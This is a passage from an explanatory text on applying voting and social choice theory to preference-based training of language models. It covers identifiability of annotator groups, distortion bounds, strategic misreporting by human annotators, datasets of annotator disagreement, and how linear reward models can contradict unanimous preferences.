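where $l_2$ counts as 1 if there are no such slates.

Two groups therefore require a sum of at least 4. Pairwise comparisons alone do not reach this, and neither do full rankings of three responses, which are equivalent to reporting the top two and give a sum of 3. Rankings of the same three responses therefore cannot show which two Plackett-Luce groups the annotators came from, however many annotators there are.

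With at least four responses, Zhao and Xia prove that any of the following is enough to identify two groups:

- each annotator's top three, in order
- each annotator's top two, in order, together with pairwise comparisons
- full rankings of slates of four
- first choices from slates of two, three and four

The last item works even though a first choice contains little information, because changing the slate can reveal the groups. Luce's independence assumption holds within each group, but it can fail in a mixture. In Xu and colleagues' pet example, "dog" and "cat" tie until "feline" is added to the slate and takes half of the votes for "cat". Choices from a single slate size wouldn't show this change.

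InstructGPT's slates of four to nine responses were long enough in principle to separate two groups, though even full rankings of nine responses can't identify five groups. But the theory assumes that each group follows Plackett-Luce and that the exact ranking probabilities are known for the same set of responses. Most developers collect only a few rankings of each slate, so they would have to assume that the same groups appear across many prompts.

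Even a reward model that fits the rankings perfectly would not show which group has stronger preferences. Each group's rewards have no natural zero, and their spacing depends on how consistently the group chooses. People who care a lot but label carelessly can produce the same rankings as people who care a little and label carefully.

### How much average satisfaction can be lost

The college chatbot described earlier shows what can go wrong when a method discards the strength of people's preferences. Suppose 80% of customers get a benefit of 0.1 from seeing other content, and the remaining 20% get a benefit of 1 from information about the Pell Grant. The average benefit is 0.20 for the grant information and 0.08 for the other content. If everyone always picks what they prefer, the grant information loses 80–20, even though its average benefit is 2.5 times as large. If the majority's benefit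 were only 0.001, it would be 250 times as large.

Distortion is the worst value that this ratio can take over all populations a method might face. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always achieves the best possible average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply the idea to language models. They assume that each annotator has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability

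$$\sigma\big(\eta\,[u(x) - u(y)]\big),$$

where a larger η means that choices follow utilities more reliably. This is a Bradley-Terry model for each person, so annotators can want completely different things.

Under this assumption, annotators' mistakes are useful because people make more of them when they care less. If η is 4.6, someone choosing between a response worth 1 and a response worth 0 picks the wrong one 1% of the time. The well-off customers, who care only slightly, would choose the other content 61% of the time, while the customers who need the grant information would choose that information 99% of the time. Overall, the grant information would win 51% of its comparisons, instead of the 20% it would win if nobody made mistakes.

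This signal is imperfect because the logistic curve flattens out. A preference ten times as strong doesn't change the probability of a choice ten times as much. If 18.7% of customers needed the grant information instead of 20%, the vote would be an exact tie, although the grant information would still provide 2.3 times as much benefit on average. Gölz and colleagues use a population like this to prove that some loss is unavoidable. A small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special response and nothing from the others, while the majority gets a small benefit from every response except that one. The right mix makes every contest a tie, so no method can find the special response except by luck. With one comparison per annotator and enough responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

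$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

Nash learning, which trains a policy that no other policy beats on average, achieves this bound. The Nash policy must at least tie with the policy that has the highest average utility. Bounding the logistic curve above and below with straight lines then limits how far apart their average utilities can be. Gölz and colleagues need this step twice for the Borda count, because the Borda winner has only done well against the average opponent and may never have been compared directly with the best response, so their upper bound for Borda is $D(\eta)^2$.

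| Chance of picking a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Nash learning | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 3.46 | 12.0 |

Borda's true distortion is strictly higher than Nash learning's, and the ratio between them approaches at least two as η grows. The guarantees get worse as annotators choose more accurately, because accurate choices carry less information about how strongly people prefer one response to another.

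These figures ignore the penalty that keeps a policy near its reference model. With the penalty included, Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, but the distortion of standard RLHF can grow exponentially with η. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most people's favourite response dominates the comparison data, but the reference model almost never writes it, so the penalty keeps the trained policy from adopting it. That leaves two other responses, one slightly useful to nearly everyone and one very useful to a tiny minority. Both usually lose to the favourite, but the minority's response loses slightly less often, so it gets the higher reward. Most people would prefer the widely useful response in a direct comparison between the two, but such comparisons are too rare to affect the fit.

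This example depends on a large mismatch between the responses annotators compare and the ones the model writes. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) suggests that Borda will probably do better without such a mismatch. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues also focus on the mismatch in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, whose subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". Developers who sample their slates from the reference model are closer to the case without a large mismatch, for which Gölz and colleagues leave open the exact distortion of RLHF.

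Knowing more about users can reduce the loss. If half of the users benefit only from one response and half only from another, no single policy can give them an average utility above 1/2, but a model that knows each user's group can give everyone a utility of 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that takes group membership into account, even when groups overlap, and match the bound $D(\eta)$ for every group at once as the data grow. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite that the policy is free to choose, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, the method can't improve on $D(\eta)$.

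### Whether longer ballots help

In the classic version of distortion, people choose without error and each person's utilities add up to 1. Under these assumptions, ranking the top two or three responses instead of naming one gives a rule that must pick a single winner little more useful information about preference strength. The plurality winner among m responses is the favourite of at least 1/m of the voters, who must each value it at 1/m or more. Its average utility is therefore at least 1/m², so its distortion is at most m². Gölz and colleagues cite earlier results showing that no rule that always picks a definite winner can do better than the order of m², even with complete rankings. Reporting the top two, the top three or the whole list therefore improves the guarantee by at most a constant factor. Rules that choose at random can do better, but their distortion still grows at least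 as fast as √m.

The Borda count has infinite distortion in this setting. Suppose half of the annotators rank four responses ABDC, the other half rank them CBDA, and each annotator values only their favourite. B wins the Borda count with an average of 2 points, against 1.5 for A and C, even though no annotator values it.

Gölz and colleagues find it unnatural that this version of distortion favours plurality, and they consider random choices a more practical assumption. The result depends heavily on how people make mistakes. If each annotator picked a response with a probability equal to its utility, the first-choice totals would be unbiased estimates of total utility, and with enough votes the best response would win under plurality. Developers don't know whether real annotators choose this way, follow the Bradley-Terry model or do neither.

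### When the voters are prompts

Rankings can mislead even when all the annotators agree. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) describe a language model as a set of learned "circuits", or ways of answering, plus a mechanism that sends each query to one of them. In their account, post-training changes only the mechanism, and the queries act as voters and the circuits as candidates.

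In their simplest example, the model can't tell three queries apart, so it must use the same circuit for all of them. With illustrative numbers, the utilities might be:

| Circuit | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Alternative method | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Careful checking | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

Careful checking is by far the best choice overall, but it isn't the best answer to any single query. An annotator who prefers a clean solution to a slightly longer one will rank the direct method higher on the first two queries, and the ranking doesn't show that the direct method fails completely on the third. A different voting rule would not help here, because the direct method also has the most first places and wins both of its head-to-head contests.

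Zhao and colleagues prove a general limit for any pretrained model and any training algorithm that receives only preferences. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, for some set of utilities the trained model is worse than the best achievable one by a factor of at least order √m, where m is the number of circuits. They argue that this is one reason RLHF has been less successful at teaching reasoning than instruction following. Habits such as backtracking make a model more reliable across many problems, but they can make any single answer look worse.

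The problem would disappear if the model could recognize each query. Rankings would then be enough to teach it to use the direct method for the first two and the alternative method for the third, for a total of 3. Zhao and colleagues think this is often unrealistic because there are far more possible queries than a model can tell apart in advance. Developers could tell annotators not to penalize unnecessary backtracking, but only if they already know that backtracking is useful.

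A more general remedy is to train on scores as well as rankings. InstructGPT's developers collected both but used only the rankings to train the reward model. Scores are hard to give consistently, though, and one person's 6 out of 7 may be another's 4. Halpern and colleagues mention using the time an annotator takes to choose, which requires no extra questions. Response times can indicate how strong a preference is, which the choice alone does not.

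## How annotators could gain by misreporting their rankings

So far, we have assumed that annotators report their true preferences. But an annotator who cares about what the trained model writes can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking. In the running example, this works under all three standard losses.

| Loss | Honest winner | Misreport | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-versus-rest | A | Two CBA annotators put B first | B |
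| All-pairs | B | Two CBA annotators report CAB | C |
| Full-ranking | C | One BCA annotator reports BAC | B |

Under the best-versus-rest loss, A leads with 10 first places, against 9 for B and 6 for C. The six annotators who rank the responses CBA like A least, and their favourite, C, is in last place. If two of them rank B first instead, B wins with 11 first places. Voting theorists call this tactic compromising, which means abandoning a favourite that is unlikely to win to stop something worse, as supporters of small parties often do in elections.

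Under the all-pairs loss, B leads C by 27 points to 26. The CBA annotators already rank C first, so they can't raise it further, but they can lower B by ranking it last. If two of them report CAB, B falls to 25 points and C wins. Ranking a strong rival below its true place is called burying. It can backfire, because each false report also gives A a point. If five or all six of the CBA annotators try it, their least favorite response, A, wins.

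Burying also works under the full-ranking loss. A single annotator can put B ahead of C, because C's lead is tiny and last place counts heavily. If one BCA annotator reports BAC, the fitted strengths become about 0.267 for A, 0.375 for B and 0.358 for C.

Rules that follow the majority are also vulnerable to burying. In the annotators' true rankings, C beats each rival 13–12. If two BCA annotators report BAC, A beats C 14–11, which creates a cycle that the true rankings don't contain. The Kemeny rule then overrides the narrowest majority, C over B, and ranks B first.

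### Why no reasonable rule prevents it

A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the other voters report. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that strategyproof rules are almost useless, and Mark Satterthwaite proved the same result independently in 1975. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that meets these conditions:

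- It always returns a single winner, without using chance.
- It accepts every combination of rankings.
- At least three different alternatives can win.

If such a rule is strategyproof, it is a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins.

Asking for scores instead of rankings doesn't stop annotators from gaining by misreporting. Gibbard derived the theorem from a more general result about games, and that result also covers systems where people give scores.

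A voting rule can be strategyproof if one of the conditions is dropped. With only two possible winners, majority voting is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help that option. Limiting the possible rankings also works. Suppose the responses can be arranged on a line, for example from shortest to longest, and each annotator has an ideal length and likes responses less the further they are from it. Choosing the median annotator's ideal is then strategyproof, because annotators can't pull the median closer to their own ideal by exaggerating in either direction. The three responses in the running example can't be arranged this way, because that would require one of them never to be ranked last, and each is ranked last by some annotators.

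Adding chance to the voting rule does little to prevent gains from misreporting. Gibbard (1977) proved in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that every strategyproof lottery is a random mixture of rules that each either let only one person affect the outcome or let only two fixed responses win. If the lottery must also never return a response when everyone prefers some other one, only mixtures of dictatorships remain. The fair version is the random dictatorship described earlier, which is the only strategyproof rule among those compared on the running example.

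### What carries over to rewards and policies

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) argues that strategyproofness is less pressing when the output is a set of rewards instead of a single winner, and when there are very many possible responses.

But annotators who misreport presumably care about what the model writes, and training uses the rewards to determine which responses it writes. The first theorem applies to a policy that always writes the highest-reward response, since that is a voting rule, and the second applies to a policy that gives each response some probability, since that is a lottery.

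If the reference model writes A, B and C equally often and β = 1, a policy trained to the exact optimum of the best-versus-rest loss matches random dictatorship, so honesty is the best strategy. An annotator who ranks C first, B second and A third would, by naming B as best, only move 4 percentage points of probability from their first choice to their second.

With β = 0.5, the probabilities are proportional to the squares of the first-place shares. Honest reports give 46% for A, 37% for B and 17% for C. If one CBA annotator names B first instead of C, the probabilities become 44%, 44% and 11%. If A is worth nothing to this annotator, they gain when B is worth more than about 77% as much to them as C. The weaker penalty makes misreporting worthwhile, even though the reports and the loss are the same as before.

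At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the policy comes close to picking a single winner. If all annotators reported honestly, A would be about 194 times as likely as B. After the two CBA annotators switch, B would be about 117 times as likely as A.

### How often manipulation is possible

The theorems show that every reasonable rule can be manipulated for some set of rankings, but not how common such sets are. To estimate this, researchers usually choose a model of voters' preferences and calculate how often a coalition could misreport its rankings to get a winner that all its members prefer.

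*Manipulable outcomes within the class of scoring voting rules* (Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy, 2019) assumes a very large electorate in which every division of voters among the possible rankings is equally likely. It allows coalitions of any size and assumes that voters outside the coalition don't react.

| Alternatives | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29.17% | 50.25% |
| 4 | 87.38% | 95.65% |
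| 5 | 99.51% | 99.76% |

With three alternatives, a coalition can manipulate Borda more easily than plurality because more voters can help. Suppose X narrowly leads Y, and Z is third. Under plurality, voters who rank Y first already vote for it, so only those who rank the alternatives ZYX can help Y win, by voting for Y instead of Z. Under Borda, voters who rank them YXZ can also help, by moving X from second place to last.

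*Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules* uses a different model, in which each voter picks a ranking at random and all rankings are equally likely. With three candidates and 10,000 voters, a coalition of 200 or more is highly likely to be able to manipulate either plurality or Borda. For coalitions of fewer than 25, the order reverses, and Borda is rather less vulnerable than plurality.

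Random voters produce very close elections, so a coalition always has plenty of voters who could help, and what matters is how many it needs. It typically needs more under Borda than under plurality, because the typical gap between two candidates' scores is about 1.7 times as large and each manipulator still closes it by only one point. In Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy's model, by contrast, the gaps are usually a sizeable share of the electorate, so a coalition can run out of voters who can help.

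Real electorates usually have a candidate who is stronger than the rest. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) models this by having each voter adopt the same reference ranking with probability θ and otherwise pick a ranking at random. In a large electorate, each voting rule has a threshold value of θ below which a coalition can almost always manipulate the result and above which it almost never can.

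For plurality with three candidates, the threshold is easy to derive. Let the reference ranking be XYZ. X gets a first-place share of θ + (1−θ)/3, and half of the random voters, a share of (1−θ)/2, prefer Y to X. If they all vote for Y, Y wins if

$$\frac{1-\theta}{2} > \theta + \frac{1-\theta}{3}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \theta < \frac17.$$

Under Borda the same coalition can also rank X last, which raises the threshold to 1/4. Durand's formulas give these thresholds for other numbers of candidates:

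| Rule | 3 candidates | 4 candidates | 9 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximin | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Kemeny | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Plurality | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Borda | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Maximin chooses the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is best. A rule's threshold is how much voters must agree for the rule to be safe from misreporting, so a lower threshold is better. With nine candidates, Borda is safe only if about 70% of voters share exactly the same ranking. Copeland's threshold is 0.25 for five or more candidates.

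Durand then tested the predictions on 11,215 sets of rankings derived from Netflix film ratings and 10,044 derived from political elections, with at least 1,000 voters in each set. The elections were much harder to manipulate than the film ratings, but with five candidates the rules' order of vulnerability was nearly the same in both datasets, and the model predicted it well. The main exceptions were Bucklin and Coombs, two less common rules. With three candidates in the Netflix data, plurality, Maximin and Kemeny were about equally vulnerable, and Borda was more vulnerable.

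Instant-runoff voting did best. An earlier paper by Durand, *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025), reports that it resisted every coalition in about 96% of cases in both datasets. But we can't always determine the instant-runoff winner from small slates, as explained earlier. The paper also found a Condorcet winner in 99.30% of the Netflix cases and 99.98% of the election cases. Cycles in honest rankings were therefore very rare, but a coalition can still create one by misreporting.

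### What one annotator can achieve

A single voter has much less power than a coalition, and a single voter's power shrinks as the electorate grows. *The Impact of a Coalition* (2022), by Lirong Xia, reviews proofs that under many common rules, the chance that one voter can manipulate the result falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of voters. Quadrupling the number of annotators therefore halves the upper bound on that chance.

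Committees are small enough for one vote to matter. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received one voter's utilities and limited information about the other voters, such as first-place totals or who beats whom head to head, and then chose a ranking to report. The paper measured the average gain from the reported ranking as a fraction of the utility gap between the voter's best and worst candidates.

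Borda was highly manipulable even when the network was given only the winner of each head-to-head contest. Maximin, which the paper calls Minimax, and the related rule Split Cycle were the most resistant overall. First-place totals helped the network manipulate plurality, but with six candidates they were not enough for it to gain by manipulating the other rules, except perhaps slightly under Borda.

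The gains also depended on how the researchers generated preferences. They were largest when each voter's utilities were independent random numbers, and smallest when voters and candidates were points on a plane, with voters preferring nearby candidates. In the second case, even the best networks couldn't profitably manipulate Maximin or Split Cycle.

These results are compatible with the finding that Borda resists small coalitions better than plurality. That finding concerns how often manipulation is possible with three candidates and a large electorate. Holliday and colleagues measured how much one voter gains on average in a small electorate with up to six candidates. A longer ballot gives a Borda voter more room to push a rival down.

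### Making honesty the best strategy

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study annotators who misreport to influence the final policy. They model each annotator's reward as a weighted sum of known features of a response. One of their examples has two annotators and two features, which we can call brevity and warmth. The first annotator cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Response P scores 1/2 on both features, while response Q scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth.

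A method that adds up the two rewards picks P, which totals 1, over Q, which totals 3/4. But suppose the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity. P's total falls to 1/2, so the method picks Q. The first annotator's reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the true total falls from 1 to 3/4. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a single strategic annotator can reduce the average reward under one such method to almost nothing.

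Full strategyproofness can greatly reduce average reward, though. A proof based on Gibbard's results shows that, in the worst case, any strategyproof training method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, which is 4% for 25 annotators. For instance, a dictatorship might choose a response that only the dictator values, even though another response would have pleased everyone almost as much as that one pleases the dictator.

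They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each annotator's feature weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy that performs best under pessimistic assumptions about the estimation errors. Suppose three of five annotators give warmth a weight of −0.2 and the other two give it 0.1. One of those two could make the average positive by reporting a weight of 1, but the median would stay at −0.2.

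The guarantee assumes that the policy can adjust each feature independently of the others. With perfect estimates, the method would then make responses as warm as possible if most annotators like warmth, and as cold as possible if most dislike it. This is a majority vote between two outcomes, so annotators can't gain by misreporting their rankings. Real features are rarely so independent. For example, a response can't be both as short and as detailed as possible.

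With d features and n comparisons per annotator, the most that an annotator can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$. The policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

ignoring constants, logarithms and how well the data cover the relevant responses. The second term grows with the number of annotators, so twice as many annotators would each have to make four times as many comparisons to keep it the same. The bound contains this factor of k even if all the annotators want the same thing. The first term depends on the median weights approaching the average weights as more annotators join, which might not happen if a minority cares about a feature much more strongly than the majority.

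Payments are another way to encourage honesty. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups, such as hospitals with different specialties, that share the cost of fine-tuning one model. Each group reports its size and its reward model, and training maximizes the total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model. Without payments, a group can nearly always gain by exaggerating, for example by reporting an even lower reward for its least favourite response.

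The proposed remedy extends a classic auction design, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. Each group pays for the loss its participation causes the others. In the example with P and Q, the outcome would be P if only the second annotator took part. If the first annotator joins and reports honestly, the outcome is still P, so they pay nothing and keep their reward of 1/2. If they misreport, the outcome is Q, which is worth 3/4 to them, but they must pay the 1/2 that the second annotator loses, which leaves them with 1/4.

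Sun and colleagues tested the scheme with Llama-2 7B and two simulated groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. Without payments, a group gained by overstating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group, but with payments honesty was best in every case. Calculating the exact payments requires an extra training run for each group. To reduce the computation, Sun and colleagues suggest approximating the payments by using saved intermediate models or stopping the extra runs early. The scheme doesn't work for objectives that aren't sums over groups, such as Nash welfare. It also seems better suited to customers who commission a model together than to contractors, who expect to be paid for their labels.

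A developer could also train an aggregation method to keep the gain from misreporting small. Researchers have tried this for auctions, but An and Du warn that the search for profitable misreports during training can miss some. A method may therefore look safe even though a more thorough search would find profitable misreports. An and Du list resistance to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

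Deliberate data corruption, in which an attacker alters training data to damage a model, is a different problem and needs its own defences.

### What an annotator would need to know

To manipulate the result, an annotator needs a good idea of how the others will report. Under the best-versus-rest loss, the CBA annotators in the running example have to know that A and B are the front-runners. Under the all-pairs loss, they also have to know how many of the others plan to bury B, because two or three such reports help C but five or six elect A.

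They also have to know which loss the developer uses. Ranking B first helps the CBA annotators under the best-versus-rest loss. Under the full-ranking loss, their favourite, C, already wins, but B would win if even one of them ranked B first.

A real reward model learns from many prompts at once, so to gain from one false ranking, an annotator would have to predict how it affects the rewards of responses that nobody has written yet. Broad exaggeration is easier, because an annotator who wants shorter answers can mark down every long one without knowing much about the other annotators or the loss function.

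Stanford's chapter on aggregation warns that annotators may label strategically if they expect to benefit, but it reports no actual cases. Kleine Buening and colleagues' results are theoretical, and Sun and colleagues simulated the misreports, so neither paper provides evidence about how real annotators behave. Voting experiments provide some evidence. Holliday and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Kube and Puppe of how people try to manipulate Borda elections.

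Misreports would also be hard to spot in annotation data. In the running example, the annotator who reports BAC instead of BCA submits the same ranking as two honest annotators.

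## Whether real annotation resembles an election

In an election, many voters judge the same candidates, just as 25 annotators rank the same three responses in the running example. Most annotation projects, however, usually pay for only one judgement of each slate, so for most prompts there is no profile or majority, and a voting rule has nothing to combine.

Dai and Fleisig compare elections and preference training on four points:

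| | Election | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | A fixed, finite list | Unlimited prompts and responses, of which annotators see a sample |
| Voters | A fixed group, who often rank every alternative | Annotators who may not represent the users and who each compare a few responses |
| Result | One winner, or the top few | A score for any response, including ones nobody has judged |
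| Test of success | Properties of the voting rule, or how much satisfaction it loses | Performance on all possible prompts and responses |

The electoral equivalent of a reward model would be a rule that could also score candidates who had not yet entered the race.

Dai and Fleisig still think voting theory is useful. They divide preference training into two problems, generalizing to new responses and combining the judgements of people who disagree, and say that research has focused almost exclusively on the first. They also adapt some of voting theory's requirements to cover unseen responses. Under their version of unanimity, if everyone in the population would prefer one response to another by more than some margin, the preferred response's reward must be higher by more than that margin, even if no annotator compared the two.

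Their version of Condorcet consistency changes the original idea more, because it replaces the majority with the average strength of preference in the population. If two people slightly prefer X and a third strongly prefers Y, the majority prefers X, but the adapted condition can favour Y.

### Pooling votes across prompts

The main reply to the one-annotator objection is that a reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it combines annotators' judgements even if no two of them saw the same responses.

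Suppose 100 prompts each have a blunt and a gentle response, and a different annotator judges each prompt. Sixty choose the blunt response and 40 the gentle one. If tone is the only difference the reward model can use, it adds the same amount $w$ to every blunt response, and the loss is

$$-60 \log \sigma(w) - 40 \log \sigma(-w).$$

The minimum is at $w = \log(60/40)$, or about 0.41, which is the gap the model would learn if all 100 annotators had voted on one pair. The blunt response now gets the higher reward on every prompt, including the 40 where the only annotator chose the gentle one. Xiao and colleagues' guarantee for single labels doesn't apply here because it requires rewards that can fit each label separately.

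An and Du note that reward training in general averages the loss over many annotators and contexts in this way. Halpern and colleagues add that the model must generalize from the hired annotators to a broader population of users, and to new prompts and responses.

The pooled vote is an odd election, though. Each label counts as a vote, so an annotator who judges 1,000 comparisons has 1,000 votes. The result also depends on who judges which prompts. If the annotators who like gentle answers happen to label the medical prompts, and those who like blunt answers label the programming prompts, the model may learn that medical answers should be gentle and programming answers blunt, even if no annotator thinks the topic should affect the tone.

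Nobody decides how many prompts each annotator's vote affects. That depends on how the network generalizes, and real networks fall between two extremes. A network that memorized every prompt would leave each result to the one annotator who ranked that prompt. If the network responded only to tone, all the rankings would amount to a single vote on tone, applied to every prompt.

Developers make other choices about the electorate. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that pipelines differ strikingly in how many annotators they use and how they tabulate the judgements, and that technical reports often give only some of the reasons, or none. Developers also decide whether to remove annotators who give too many unexpected answers. Removing them makes sense if there is one right standard, but in an election it would mean disqualifying voters for holding minority views.

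### How much annotators disagree

How the votes are combined matters only if annotators disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual labels for two datasets previously published with only combined labels.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Response pairs | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
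| Pairs with strong preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.27 | 0.39 |

A pair counts as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. Kappa measures agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This version penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The original HelpSteer2 release left out pairs with high disagreement, so developers who trained on it saw more consensus than the annotators had.

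Zhang and colleagues examined samples of the diverging pairs by hand to find the causes, and a pair could have several. Length was the most common, in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, the two responses to a prompt about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Formatting played a part in 20% of the MultiPref pairs and 32% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, an ambiguous prompt in 20% and 22%, aesthetic taste in 14% and 22%, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. They conclude that individual preferences or underspecified prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements, and that most were not annotation mistakes.

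The hand analysis is weaker evidence of lasting differences in taste than it seems. It covered only pairs that annotators disagreed about, and pairs they agreed about may differ in length and formatting just as often. It also can't show whether the same annotators would make the same choices again.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of whether people's preferences stay the same over time. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response only 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called one response much better (74%) than when they had called it slightly better (59%).

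Suppose that all annotators have the same preferences, but each picks the response they prefer only 80% of the time. Each would then repeat their own choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and any two would agree equally often. In a group of four, at least one would dissent on 59% of pairs. That is more than the 39% in MultiPref, although the MultiPref figure excludes pairs with only slight preferences. Noise alone could therefore produce disagreement on this scale. But ten people are a small sample, and they compared how language models use memory, which may be unusually hard to judge.

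Other datasets show more agreement. For *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data automatically, people who compared 300 pairs of responses agreed with one another almost 80% of the time. Language models that judged the same pairs agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. Replacing people with models will make the labels more consistent without reducing disagreement among users.

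People can also disagree about which response is best while agreeing about which ones are good enough. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reports on 107 prompts with three annotators each. Of these prompts, 79.4% had more than one response that at least two annotators accepted, and only 19.6% had exactly one. Counting every response that a majority accepted, instead of one winner per prompt, reversed the top two places in the overall ranking.

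In theory, the all-pairs loss should give nearly equal rewards to two responses that split annotators evenly. But when Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on all the individual labels, the reward gaps on divisive pairs were similar to those on pairs with high agreement. This is probably because the network applies general tendencies, such as a preference for longer answers, even to prompts where people disagree about them. Models that predicted a distribution of rewards were better at telling divisive pairs from the rest.

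### A dataset that used a voting rule

At least one large public dataset resolves disagreements between annotators with ranked pairs, a voting rule from Nicolaus Tideman, who also introduced the clone requirement. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote, rated and ranked messages in 35 languages. Several volunteers independently ranked the replies to each message, and the project used ranked pairs to merge their rankings.

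Ranked pairs goes through the majority preferences from strongest to weakest and accepts each one unless it would form a cycle with those already accepted. In the running example, it accepts B over A with 15 votes, then C over A and C over B with 13 each, which gives the order C, B, A. In the earlier cycle among D, E and F, it accepts E over F with 15 votes and D over E with 14, then rejects F over D with 11, which gives the order D, E, F. In both cases, the Kemeny order is the same.

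Ranked pairs probably mattered less in practice than its complexity suggests. The published settings required three rankings and allowed at most two replies to each message, although they changed during the project. With two replies, ranked pairs is the same as a majority vote. With three replies and three annotators, the majorities in any cycle are all 2–1, so the winner depends on how the software breaks ties.

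For reward training, Kilcher and colleagues split each merged ranking into all its pairs and used the same loss as InstructGPT. This creates a two-stage election in which merging discards the margins and training pools the winners across prompts. Merging the rankings first exaggerates the majority's lead. If 60% of people prefer blunt answers, a random group of three has a majority for the blunt answer 65% of the time, which raises the pooled reward gap from 0.41 to 0.61.

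The volunteers were also more like judges applying a rulebook than voters. Their guidelines told them to rank replies by how well they followed the project's rules, with accuracy and helpfulness first, and not by personal beliefs or length. Dai and Fleisig draw a related distinction between preferences, which a developer can personalize, and judgements that have to apply to every user. The panel was uneven, since a small number of people contributed a significant share of the data and most of the 270 who answered a survey were men.

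### When responses share parameters

Pooling works because the reward model's parameters connect the responses to one another. The same connection can lead the model to rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second, a mistake that no standard voting rule makes.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves this in a setting it calls linear social choice. Each response $y$ has a list of known features $\phi(y)$, and its reward is a weighted sum of them:

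$$r(y) = \sum_k \theta_k\, \phi_k(y).$$

A developer gets a linear reward by freezing a language model and training only a final layer, which outputs the reward as a weighted sum of the model's features. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often train the rest of the model too, so the linear case is a simplification. Annotators also rank responses by weighted sums of these features, each with their own weights. A linear reward could therefore match any one annotator's ranking exactly, which would respect every unanimous preference.

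Suppose the features are detail and warmth, and there are four responses:

| Response | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| G | 1.0 | 9 |
| H | 1.1 | 10 |
| M | 8.0 | 7 |
| N | 8.1 | 1 |

Two annotators care only about detail and rank the responses N, M, H, G. The third cares only about warmth and ranks them H, G, M, N. All three prefer H to G. If each response's reward could be set independently, the rewards would follow the order of the Borda count, and H would beat G by 5 points to 2.

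The linear all-pairs fit gives detail a weight of about 0.081 and warmth a weight of about −0.025, so H's reward is about 0.017 lower than G's. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, training the policy to the exact optimum would multiply the odds of G over H by about 2.3.

Warmth gets a negative weight even though no annotator dislikes it. The comparison between M and N causes this. Two of the three annotators prefer N, so the loss is lower if N scores clearly higher than M. N has only 0.1 more detail than M, which is too little for a clear lead, but it also has 6 points less warmth, so penalizing warmth widens the lead. The unanimous preference for H over G pushes the weight on warmth up, but those responses differ by just 1 point of warmth, so the effect is too weak to make the weight positive.

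Halpern and colleagues explain the general problem similarly. The same weights have to produce the reward gaps for all the comparisons, and larger or more common differences affect the loss more. The learned reward can therefore contradict a unanimous preference about a small or rare difference.

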